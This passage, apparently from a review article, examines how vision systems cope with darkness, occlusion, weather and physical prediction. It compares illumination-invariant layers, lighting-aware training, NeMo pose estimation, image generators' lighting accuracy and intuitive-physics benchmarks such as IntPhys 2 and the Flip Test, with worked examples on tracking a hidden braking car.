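5. Rescale the picture to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and pass it to an ordinary network.

The division in the third step cancels the strength of the light. At the edge of the lane marking, the brightness changes by 120 and averages 140, so the ratio is 0.86. With a tenth of the light, the change is 12 and the average is 14, so the ratio is still 0.86.

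The layer has only one adjustable number, the width of the blur. A narrow blur keeps both fine detail and noise, while a wide one removes both. The width learned from daytime pictures was also the best for night pictures.

W cancels the strength of the light, but not its colour or the effects of shading and reflections. Lengyel and colleagues also tried versions that cancel some of these. These versions did worse than W, even though they sound better suited to a street under orange lamps, because they missed edges between weakly coloured surfaces, just as the red share misses the lane marking, and seemed to amplify the noise in dark areas.

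The physics behind the layer assumes matt, opaque surfaces and one light source that shines evenly on the whole scene, but a street at night has headlights, lit windows and shiny cars. To see whether the layer helps anyway, Lengyel and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 10,000 daytime photographs of ten kinds of object and tested it on 3,000 night-time photographs. The table shows accuracy at night, with and without data augmentation that randomly changed brightness, contrast, hue and saturation.

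| Network | Without colour augmentation | With colour augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 36.0% | 48.3% |
| ResNet-18 with W | 53.6% | 59.7% |

All four networks scored between 79 and 81% by day. The layer alone beat augmentation alone, and the two together did best. This is better evidence that physics helps than the retraining on simulated rain, because the comparison includes generic augmentation of the same photographs. Even with both, the network scored more than 20 points lower at night than by day.

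Part of the gain doesn't require physics. Many networks rescale their internal values using averages from the training images. Recalculating those averages from each batch of night photographs raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 48.3% to 55.6%, although this requires a whole batch of night photographs at once. Four older colour formulas, used as fixed preprocessing, lowered accuracy at night to between 30 and 44%, so even a soundly derived formula can do harm if it discards too much of the picture.

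The gains carried over to street scenes, where W raised the mIoU of a network trained on Cityscapes from 34.1 to 41.6 on a set of only 50 night images and from 30.6 to 34.5 on another of 151. Three methods that also used night images in training scored lower than W on both sets, but the best such method reached 49.4 and 42.5. Engineers who can collect night images should therefore probably do so, and the layer is most attractive for conditions that nobody has recorded.

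Lengyel and colleagues acknowledge that the layer removes useful colour information. Because it squares and adds the changes, its output shows that a traffic light differs in colour from its housing, but not whether the lamp is red or green. Giving the network the original colours alongside the edge map made results worse. They also point out that cameras and datasets usually process images so that pixel values are no longer proportional to light, so the layer might do better on raw sensor data.

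These results are consistent with the theorem of Chen and colleagues, which shows that no measurement can both distinguish objects and stay the same under every change in lighting. W stays the same only when the light gets stronger or weaker everywhere, so it changes if the lamp moves. The red share stays the same when a white lamp moves, but it uses three values per pixel, and the proof concerns images with one brightness value per pixel. The red share also fails to distinguish white from grey. *Surface Dependent Representations for Illumination Insensitive Image Comparison* (Osadchy, Jacobs and Lindenbaum, 2007) showed that the best way to compare images under different lighting depends on the surfaces in them. A single formula is therefore unlikely to be the best one for a whole street.

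### Representing the light instead of discarding it

A network could instead estimate the light and take it into account, as people do according to many theories of human vision. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, trained a network to keep information about the light. The physics is in the training images, which were made by ray tracing, as the simulated drops were. The network itself contains no equation of light.

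The House100KLighting dataset comes from a virtual environment in which a simulated agent moved along a path of 102,197 steps. At each step the software rendered ten pictures, one in the default light and nine under different skyboxes, which are surrounding images that light the scene. The resulting million or so pictures have no object labels, but the software recorded where the agent stood and which skybox it used.

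The training is a form of contrastive learning. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the loss is low when matching pictures have similar lists and other pictures have different ones. In the standard version, two pictures match if they show nearly the same view, whatever the light, which pushes the network to discard the light. Zhu and colleagues added a second output in which two pictures match if they have the same lighting, whatever they show. The full loss is

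$$L = L_{\text{content}} + \alpha L_{\text{light}},$$

and the best of the three values they tried for the weight $\alpha$ was 1. An eighth of the output numbers represent lighting and the rest represent content. Both parts of the loss adjust all the layers before the outputs.

Zhu and colleagues tested how well the network identifies objects and lighting by freezing it and training a simple classifier on its output. To test how well it locates objects, they built it into a detector and trained it further. They compared it with a network trained by standard contrastive learning on the same virtual pictures.

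| Test | Standard training | Lighting-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in ImageNet | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Naming objects in dark photographs (ExDark) | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Naming the type of lighting in ExDark | 50.1% | 52.8% |
| Finding objects in PASCAL VOC (average precision) | 48.6 | 48.9 |

The gains are small. For naming objects in the dark, where a better treatment of light should help most, the gain of 0.2 points is smaller than the standard error. Accuracy on that test was 29.9% when the classifier received only the content numbers, and adding the lighting numbers reduced it by a point. Learning about light during training may still have improved the content numbers. On ImageNet, though, the classifier did better with both sets of numbers than with the content numbers alone.

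Zhu and colleagues also tried increasing lighting's share of the output numbers to half, but accuracy on ImageNet fell to 19.4%, below that of standard training. The best result, 21.9%, came from a version in which some numbers represented both the lighting and the object, perhaps because a shadow depends on both.

When simple changes to brightness, contrast and colour replaced the ray-traced lighting, the gains from lighting-aware training shrank to 0.4 or 0.5 points, within the variation between runs. This suggests that realistic lighting matters, but the classifiers in that test trained on far fewer photographs, so the gains aren't strictly comparable.

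The accuracy of about 20% on ImageNet makes it hard to judge how useful the method is in practice. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the labelled ImageNet photographs gets 76% right. A technique that adds 1.5 points to a weak network might add nothing to a strong one trained on images with many kinds of lighting. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are small and that testing the idea properly requires larger ones.

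### Fitting a three-dimensional model to a picture

Inverse rendering works back from an image to the shapes, materials and light that produced it. In the usual method, called render-and-compare, a program renders an estimated scene, measures how far the result is from the photograph, and adjusts the estimate. Because several scenes can produce the same picture, the program also needs prior information about shapes or materials.

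Comparing pixels works badly for ordinary objects. If the program's model is a blue saloon and the photograph shows a red estate car, the colours differ even when the model is in the right position. The pixel difference also tends to have many local minima, positions where every small adjustment makes the match worse although a much better match exists elsewhere.

Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021), in *NeMo*, compare the features that a neural network extracts instead of the pixels. Their task is to estimate which way an object faces, and the program works as follows:

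1. Represent each category, such as cars, by a mesh, a surface defined by points in three dimensions. Each point stores a list of numbers that describes how that part of the object typically appears to the network.
2. Run the photograph through the network, which produces a similar list for each position on a coarse grid.
3. Project the mesh onto the grid in 144 different orientations, and keep the one that matches best.
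4. Turn the mesh in small steps that improve the match, until it stops improving.

The program minimises

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{object}} \lVert f_i - \theta_i \rVert^2 \;+ \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{background}} \lVert f_i - \beta \rVert^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the list from the photograph at position $i$, $\theta_i$ is the list that the mesh predicts there, and $\beta$ is a typical list for background. Training makes the lists for different parts of the object as distinct as possible, so that a front tyre doesn't match a back tyre. It also makes them similar for cars of different colours and shapes.

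The model handles occlusion by matching a position inside the object's outline to the background when the background fits better than the object. Suppose the mesh predicts a tyre with features (1, 0), the background is (0, 0), and a pedestrian in front of the tyre produces (0.1, 0.2). The squared distance is 0.85 to the tyre and 0.05 to the background, so the model marks the position as hidden. The pedestrian then has little influence on the estimated direction of the car.

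Wang and colleagues tested NeMo on photographs of 12 kinds of object, with other objects pasted over them. A predicted orientation counts as correct if it is within 30 degrees of the true one. StarMap, a rival method, detects particular points on the object, and the ResNet-50 sorts orientations into classes.

| Share of the object hidden | StarMap | ResNet-50 | NeMo, detailed meshes | NeMo, one box per category |
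|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 87.6% | 84.1% | 86.1% |
| 20 to 40% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 76.0% |
| 40 to 60% | 47.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% | 63.9% |
| 60 to 80% | 22.9% | 43.1% | 41.3% | 46.8% |

NeMo is slightly worse than competing models on this measure when nothing is hidden. Under occlusion, it has a modest advantage over ResNet-50, although the version with detailed meshes isn't better at every occlusion level. The advantage is much larger when estimates must be within 10 degrees. With 40 to 60% of the object hidden, the box version met that threshold 32.0% of the time, compared with 18.6% for ResNet-50.

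A plain box worked better than a detailed mesh. Wang and colleagues suspect that simplifying the original meshes removed important parts. NeMo still works without accurate geometry, which partly answers the objection that physical models are too idealised for real objects. But it does depend on the special training that makes the network's features distinct. Without that training, accuracy on unobstructed objects fell from 86.7% to 69.7% for a version with several boxes per category. Removing the mechanism for hidden parts lowered that version's accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, even when most of the object was hidden.

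On OOD-CV-v2, Zhao and colleagues found that NeMo beat ResNet-50 by about 8 points for unfamiliar shapes and 12 for unfamiliar poses. Under occlusion, its lead was 21 points in one of the paper's tables and 9 in another. In bad weather it had almost no lead.

NeMo models the geometry of how an object projects onto a picture, but not light, fog or water. Its features come from an ordinary convolutional network, and if fog distorts them, the mesh can't be matched to them reliably. Augmentation with AugMix raised NeMo's accuracy in bad weather from 49.8% to 56.7%, about as much as it helped ResNet-50. NeMo might work better with a drop on the lens, which hides part of an object, but neither group tested that.

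The method is also slow. Each picture took about 8 seconds on one graphics processor, during which a car at 48 km/h travels 107 m. Newer hardware or fewer starting orientations would shorten this time. Every object category also needs its own trained network, a mesh or box, and training photographs with labelled orientations. An unusual object in the street, such as a disco ball, would have no mesh. In these tests the program was also given each object's position and size, which a car's software would have to estimate.

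### Whether image generators have learned optics

Lengyel, Zhu, Wang and their colleagues all worked with networks and datasets that are small by current standards. Large image generators have trained on far more pictures, and if they have learned how light behaves from those pictures alone, building that physics into a model by hand may be unnecessary.

Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026), in *Shedding Light*, tested 16 generators released over four years. They used photographs of 1,006 indoor scenes in which a flash had lit the room from different directions. Each photograph includes a matt grey ball, whose shading shows where the light comes from. The test works as follows:

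1. Cover the real ball with a flat grey circle, and ask the generator to paint a matt grey ball there that matches the lighting.
2. Discard results that aren't properly shaded balls.
3. Find the direction of the light on the painted ball by inverse rendering, adjusting a simulated ball and lamp until they match it.
4. Measure the angle between that direction and the true one.

The median error ranged from 11.4 degrees for FLUX.1 Fill to 34.8 degrees for Stable Diffusion 3.5. A direction chosen at random would have a median error of 90 degrees, so every model had learned something about light. The best models may be more accurate than these figures, because the measuring method was off by about 9 degrees on photographs of real balls.

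Each photograph had a second ball in another place, where the light arrived from a slightly different direction. For 12 of the 16 models, the typical change in light direction between the two painted balls was within 5 degrees of the real change. To match that change, a model has to represent roughly where the lamp is in the room, so the models weren't just copying the brightness of nearby surfaces.

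However, the errors were systematic. The models tended to draw the balls as if the light came from closer to the front than it did. Leaving out the three worst models, the typical error was about 12 degrees when the light came from the front, 20 to 23 degrees from the sides, and 42 degrees from above and behind the ball. Of the directions tested, this last one is closest to a low sun ahead of a car. The models also had trouble separating how reflective a surface is from the light falling on it. When Giroux and colleagues asked for balls with different albedos, the brightness of the generated balls hardly changed.

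Making models larger doesn't seem to have fixed this. FLUX.1 Fill, released in November 2024, was the most accurate model in a test that included much newer ones. The FLUX.2 model with 32 billion parameters had an error of 15.8 degrees, and the one with 9 billion had 15.7. Giroux and colleagues suggest that companies train generators to please people, who often miss lighting errors of less than 30 or 40 degrees. If so, the lack of progress reflects what the models were trained for and doesn't prove that learning from data has reached a limit.

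The benchmark covers only indoor scenes lit by a single flash, so it provides no evidence about sunlight, fog or wet glass. It also tests how well a model renders light, and a detector may need much less than that to find a pedestrian. The errors matter more directly if engineers use generated pictures as training data for cars, as Giroux and colleagues warn. A person checking the pictures would probably miss a shadow that points 40 degrees the wrong way, and the network would learn from it.

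## Tests of intuitive physics, and whether it would help in bad weather

Most of the methods described so far add optics to a vision system. Intuitive physics might instead help a system infer what a degraded image doesn't show. Researchers have tested whether networks learn intuitive physics far more often than whether it helps them in rain or glare, so much of the case for using it in bad weather still rests on argument.

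### From infants to prediction errors

Babies can't describe what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, an infant watches two similar events, one impossible, and a longer look at the impossible one is taken as a sign of surprise. Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used this method in 1985 to study whether five-month-olds expect a hidden object to keep existing. In later experiments, infants a few months old looked longer when a box with too little support didn't fall. Looking time is an indirect measure, since a baby may prefer one of the scenes for other reasons. Experimenters reduce that problem by first repeating ordinary versions of the event until the novelty wears off.

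Results like these led to the core knowledge hypothesis, which holds that people are born with specialised systems for reasoning about objects, space and number, or develop them very early. In 2013, Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people predict physical events by running rough simulations in their heads (summarised in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai, 2026). Someone looking at a wobbly stack of blocks doesn't know exactly where each block is, so the simulation would run several times from slightly different positions. If the stack falls in seven runs out of ten, the person judges that it will probably fall.

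An engineer could copy this by giving a machine a list of objects and a physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in video games. At the other extreme, a network could learn to predict the pixels of the next frame with no built-in concept of an object. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a design between these two, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

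### How V-JEPA predicts, and what "surprise" measures

Meta's V-JEPA has two main parts. An encoder turns a video into lists of numbers called features. A predictor takes the features of a video with parts masked out and estimates the features of the missing parts. Training on unlabeled videos adjusts both to make the estimates more accurate.

Predicting features is easier than predicting pixels because the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf in a gust. Training penalizes a pixel-predicting network for every misplaced leaf, whereas V-JEPA can in principle encode only that a tree is present.

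To test a trained model on a video $V$, researchers take a window of $M$ frames that starts at frame $w$. The first $C$ frames are the context, and the model has to predict the features of the others. The surprise is

$$S_w = d\big(\,p(f(V_{w:w+C})),\; f'(V_{w+C:w+M})\,\big),$$

where $f$ and $f'$ are the encoders for the context and the target, $p$ is the predictor and $d$ is a distance. Despite its name, surprise is only a prediction error. The window then slides along the video, and the researchers take either the average or the maximum of the errors.

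Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and a model predicts the features (0.8, 0.3). In the possible video, the ball reappears and the observed features are (0.7, 0.2), so the average error is 0.1. In the impossible video, the ball never reappears and the observed features are (0.1, 0.2), so the average error is 0.4. The model passes because its error, or "surprise", is higher for the impossible video. It would also pass if the errors were 0.100 and 0.101, because the test only checks which is larger, and random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

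Garrido and colleagues ran V-JEPA on three sets of such pairs without training it on any of them. It identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes, but in only 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. On a separate IntPhys test of single videos, V-JEPA matched or beat people recruited online on every property tested. Both V-JEPA and the people did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

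The model's success depended heavily on the kind of event. A smaller version scored 98.1% on GRASP's tests of whether unsupported objects fall, against 58.4% for untrained networks. But it did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions, or on solidity, the rule that objects can't pass through each other. Untrained networks should score 50%, so their 58.4% suggests that the videos contain some accidental clue. Garrido and colleagues also chose the context length separately for each property to get the best score, which slightly inflates every model's results.

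They found above-chance performance even after training on only 128 hours of video, and argued that intuitive physics therefore needn't be built in by hand. That is a point in favour of learning from data in the debate about physics-aware perception.

### Harder scenes

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, with 1,416 videos of realistic computer-generated scenes. In every scene, an object is hidden for a while, either by a moving screen or because the camera turns away and back. The videos come in groups of four, arranged so that the same outcome is possible in one pair and impossible in the other. For example, a ball should bounce off a brick in its path but roll straight on if there is no brick. A model therefore can't pass by learning that straight paths are normal.

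| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (video generator) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not listed | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The gap between people and models is larger than it looks, because people rated one video at a time, while the four predictive models had the easier task of comparing pairs. The models' main-set figures are also the best of several runs with different settings. V-JEPA 2, trained on eleven times as many clips as the first version, did slightly better on the new test and worse on the old one.

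Limited memory explains some of the failures. V-JEPA did best with a window of 16 frames at 6 frames a second, or 2.7 seconds, which Bordes and colleagues point out is too short to solve most of the scenes. V-JEPA 2's best window was 8 seconds long and it still scored 57.5%, so a longer window isn't enough by itself. In one simple scene, V-JEPA had enough context to include a ball's disappearance almost 200 frames earlier, but its surprise was no higher when the ball failed to reappear.

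Physics-IQ tests video generators on a wider range of physics. It covers fluids, magnetism, heat and optics as well as solid objects, so it overlaps a little with the physics of weather. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) gave generators the start of a real video and compared their continuations with what happened next. They conclude that models may be able to learn some physical principles from observation alone, but that significant challenges remain.

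### Boxes a few millimetres from the edge

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether video generators show the right physical outcome, because a video can look convincing and still show the wrong one. It uses 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures in which a small difference reverses what happens next, such as a box resting just inside or just past its tipping point on a table edge. A video generator continues each picture, and two other AI models judge which outcome the video shows. A pair counts as correct only if both outcomes are right, so random guessing scores 25% and giving the same answer for both pictures scores 0%.

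The best of 11 generators, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, scored 18.3% overall. It scored 31.3% on realistic scenes, and no generator scored above 5.3% on simulated ones. Scores fell below chance because the generators usually produced the same outcome for both pictures in a pair. Among pairs with clear outcomes, this happened in 72% of the realistic pairs and 89% of the simulated pairs.

Luo and colleagues also moved the objects in small steps from clearly stable to clearly unstable, and the three generators they tested this way hardly changed their predictions, even at the extremes. This suggests that the generators didn't fail only because a few millimetres was too strict a test, though the paper reports no human score for comparison. In another test, the generators changed their predictions as often after a harmless movement as after one of the same size that crossed the tipping point.

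Luo and colleagues then tested which stage fails. Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model, answered in words from the same pictures and got 87.3% of the realistic pairs right. When it could first write programs to measure the picture, it got 93.3%. Feeding those measurements into a physics engine changed only 4 of 761 predictions. Telling the best video generator the correct outcome raised its score from 18.3% to 73.7%. So the generators could often draw the correct outcome when told it, but they couldn't work it out from the picture.

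This finding matters for bad weather, although every picture in the test was clear. Once a system has measured how far the box overhangs, the physics is almost trivial. The hard part is measuring the overhang, which fog, glare and drops make harder. If the camera didn't record an edge, a system can't work out its position from a rule about when boxes fall.

### Laws or familiar cases

Researchers disagree about whether these models have learned general rules about objects or only match new videos to similar ones from training. Garrido and colleagues make a fair case that they learned rules. V-JEPA learned from ordinary videos of people doing things, yet it detected violations in artificial scenes that look very different. The two videos in each pair were also identical except for the violation.

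The drop from 98% to 54% on IntPhys 2 counts against them. A model that had learned in general that objects persist should apply the rule in a cluttered car park as well as on an empty stage. Luo and colleagues found a similar effect of scenery, as every generator scored 7 to 26 points higher on realistic scenes than on simulated ones. They suggest that real photographs offer familiar clues, such as a cup that visibly hangs over an edge. In their tests, bigger generators, newer versions and extra training on physical tasks made little difference.

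Another criticism of the surprise score is that it averages errors over the whole picture. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation becomes visible, and compared the surprise there with the overall surprise. For one V-JEPA model, trained on video from cameras worn by young children, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). In 19 of those, the overall score was right but the score at the violation was wrong, so the model passed because of errors elsewhere in the picture.

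That model was an early checkpoint. It got 66 pairs right overall and 71 at the violation, both below the 75 expected from guessing. After much more training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, but they also agreed on 89% before any training, so agreement doesn't prove understanding. Xu and Cai found problems in stronger models too. In one example, V-JEPA 2 had a larger error for the possible event, perhaps because only the possible video contained a moving object.

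*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) argues more generally that a benchmark score alone can't fully separate sensitivity to physics from a general ability to follow changes over time. The evidence fits a model that has learned some regularities about objects and applies them unreliably outside simple scenes. It doesn't show whether the model lacks a rule, a long enough memory or a good enough measurement of the scene. A model with the right rule could fail in the same ways if its memory were too short or its measurements were poor.

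A regularity that holds on most streets would be useful to a car, whether or not it counts as a law, if it supplies information that the weather has removed.

### A drop in front of a braking car

Object persistence is the expectation most likely to help. If a drop hides the car ahead, a system that expects objects to persist can keep the car in its model of the road and estimate where it is. The simplest estimate assumes that the car keeps its speed. If the car is in fact braking at $a$ metres per second squared, then after $t$ seconds the estimate is wrong by

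$$\tfrac{1}{2} a t^2.$$

For firm braking at 6 m/s², the error grows as follows.

| Time hidden | Error in the car's position |
|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 0.5 m |
| 1 s | 3 m |
| 2 s | 12 m |
| 3 s | 27 m |

After 0.4 seconds the error is small compared with the length of a car, but after 3 seconds it can be fatal. Suppose both cars start at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 40 m apart. After 3 seconds the estimate still puts the gap at 40 m, but the actual gap is 13 m and the car ahead has slowed to 2 m/s.

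More knowledge of physics doesn't remove this error, because no law of motion determines whether a driver brakes, but it does limit it. If cars rarely brake harder than 6 m/s², the hidden car is probably somewhere in a 27 m stretch of road, and a cautious system would slow down as though the car were at the near end. This is a good use of physics, but it requires only one line of mechanics, not a learned model of the world. Tracking programs have long predicted objects' positions in much this way.

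How long a drop hides something depends on how the object moves across the picture. The core of the 4 mm drop close to the lens covers 0.04 radians. A pedestrian half a metre wide who crosses the road 20 m away at 1.5 m/s moves 0.075 radians a second, so the core hides them completely for only 0.2 seconds. A car ahead in the same lane barely moves across the picture, so the drop can keep hiding much of it until the drop runs or is wiped away. Persistence therefore works well for the pedestrian but badly for the car, and it doesn't help with someone the system has never seen.

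The memory failures on IntPhys 2 are also discouraging for use in bad weather. A learned model that loses track of a ball behind a screen may lose track of a cyclist behind a water droplet, whereas the programmer of a conventional tracker decides how long it keeps a hidden object in memory.

Prediction error would also be difficult to use as an alarm. It should rise when a pedestrian vanishes in the middle of the road, but also when a drop lands on the glass. To tell the two apart, the system would need to know what a drop looks like, which depends on optics.

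### Swaying branches

Wind is a better match for intuitive physics because the nuisance it creates is moving objects. A branch swings around a fixed point and stays roughly the same size in the picture, while an approaching car grows steadily. A car 60 m away that approaches at 15 m/s looks a third wider after one second, by which time the branch has started to swing back. Background subtraction can't use this difference because it only stores the usual colours of each pixel.

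The distinction takes time to appear. A branch that takes two seconds to swing back and forth moves in one direction for one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m. A system that waited for the branch to swing back before deciding would often decide too late.

Some indirect evidence suggests that V-JEPA's features contain information that could help to distinguish an approaching car from a swaying branch. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) compared V-JEPA models with other video networks on opposite actions, such as opening and closing the same fridge. A simple classifier using V-JEPA's features told the actions apart 63 to 68% of the time, against 57% for VideoMAEv2 and 61% for VideoPrism, a Google model trained partly on captioned video. Guessing gives 50%. Sensitivity to the order of events could help because an approaching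 car played backwards is a receding car, while a swaying branch looks much the same in both directions. But 68% is far from reliable, and the experiment included no footage of trees.

IntPhys 2 includes a small test that comes closer to measuring the effects of wind. Bordes and colleagues rendered five simple scenes three times each, with slight differences caused by things like drifting clouds or wind. They report that these differences can affect the answers of vision-language models, even though people would hardly notice them. They plotted V-JEPA's surprise for only one scene, and the differences had little effect on it there. But the surprise rose whenever something moved, so an alarm based on it might go off constantly in a storm.

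A shaking camera is a separate problem because it moves the whole picture. *Fovea-JEPA* (2026), a paper on recognising camera motion, adds a second branch for geometry to V-JEPA. It describes V-JEPA's possible weakness on fine geometric detail as underexplored.

### Low sun, glare and fog

A network can't infer the angle of the sun from knowing that objects fall. If it never detects a pale lorry against a bright sky, it has no object to track in later frames. Expectations about objects also can't restore a difference between the lorry and the sky that was lost when the camera's sensor saturated.

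Object persistence can still help when glare starts suddenly, as it can when a drop lands on the glass, but in both cases only briefly. Glare can last for minutes, and nobody can reliably estimate where a pedestrian will be after a minute.

In fog, the most dangerous object is often one that the system hasn't detected yet, so knowing that objects persist doesn't help at first. It becomes useful once the object is faintly visible. Suppose a detector has a 30% chance of detecting a distant car in each frame, and a 1% chance of a false alarm at the same place when the road is empty. If the system requires three detections in ten frames, it finds the car 62% of the time and raises a false alarm in about one of every 9,000 ten-frame sequences of empty road. It can combine frames only because cars don't appear and disappear from one frame to the next. The calculation assumes that errors in different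 frames are independent, and in fog they usually aren't, because the same low contrast affects every frame.

### The closest direct test

Alrasheed and colleagues also tested how well the video networks work on damaged images. They froze each network, added the same small predictor to it, and used the result to plan the movements of a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer or close a door. The snow and the impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels) come from ImageNet-C at its highest severity. For occlusion, they blanked out small random blocks of the video. Each number is the success rate over 60 attempts.

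| Network | Clean | Snow | Impulse noise | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 98.3% | 46.7% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 96.7% | 26.7% | 18.3% | 21.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 35.0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| VideoPrism | 31.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 16.7% |

The V-JEPA models do better than the others, by a margin far too large to be due to chance. Even the best model loses about half of its successes, though, so prediction in feature space reduces brittleness but does not eliminate it.

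The occlusion was also much milder than a drop on the lens, which hides the same spot in every frame. Each blank block lasted two frames, and about 30% of the video was blank at any time. If the blocks are independent, the chance that one spot stays hidden for 20 frames in a row is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. The occlusion also resembles V-JEPA's training, in which the model fills in masked parts of videos, although VideoMAEv2 trains on masked video too and failed completely.

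The experiment can't show that the advantage comes from intuitive physics. Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the robustness to V-JEPA's training objective, which doesn't reward the encoder for preserving surface details such as noise. Such an objective could make a network robust to snow even if it had learned nothing about how objects behave. The researchers also caution that the networks differ in resolution, clip length and training data, so the objective may not be the only cause.

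Scores on the physics tests don't show whether better intuitive physics makes a network more robust either. Larger versions of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 scored 87% and 59% on IntPhys, which is consistent with a link. But they scored 57.5% and 53.8% on IntPhys 2, and such a small difference could hardly explain 40 successes against 1 in the 180 attempts with damaged video. A better experiment would be to train several versions of one network to different levels of intuitive physics and test them all on the same damaged video.

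None of these studies used video with fog, glare or a wet lens, and there may not yet be a direct test of V-JEPA-type models in those conditions. The snow in ImageNet-C is added digitally to the images, and the robot worked indoors in a simulator. A first test could compare the models' accuracy on paired recordings made through wet and dry glass.

### More data, or another sensor

People who expect larger datasets to solve the problem can point out that V-JEPA learned its physics from data. They can also cite vision-language models, but the results come from two very different tests. In 2025 the best model tested on IntPhys 2 was barely above chance, and in 2026 a newer one answered 87% of Luo and colleagues' realistic pairs correctly. IntPhys 2 requires memory over several seconds, while Luo and colleagues' test uses a single picture, so the comparison shows only that the newer model can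 read a clear picture well.

Alrasheed and colleagues measured the effect of data more directly by comparing the first V-JEPA with V-JEPA 2, which has the same design but trained on eleven times as many clips for nearly three times as long. On kitchen videos, the extra training raised accuracy on clean pictures from 68.6% to 77.6%. The share of that accuracy that survived occlusion rose from 77.4% to 84.3%, but the share that survived corruptions such as snow and noise hardly changed, going from 87.4% to 85.7%. More data therefore helped the model handle missing information but did little to help it handle altered pictures. All these networks have about 300 million parameters, and much larger ones might behave differently.

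More video of the same kind may not be enough to teach a network physics, as the title of *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) suggests. According to Xu and Cai, its researchers trained V-JEPA on recordings from cameras worn by young children, and the model did poorly on IntPhys 2. Children also touch, push and drop things, which a network can't do by watching recordings. But the recordings came to only about 472 hours, so the poor result could equally be due to too little data.

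The argument for extra sensors is simpler. In the braking example, the system has to guess the position of a car it can't see. A radar whose view the drop doesn't block would measure both the distance and the closing speed, which is 18 m/s after three seconds. Even a second camera a few centimetres away might see past the drop. Replacing the guess with a measurement is more useful than having a better theory of how hidden cars behave. Intuitive physics would still help when every sensor loses the object, and in noticing when two sensors give readings that can't both be true.
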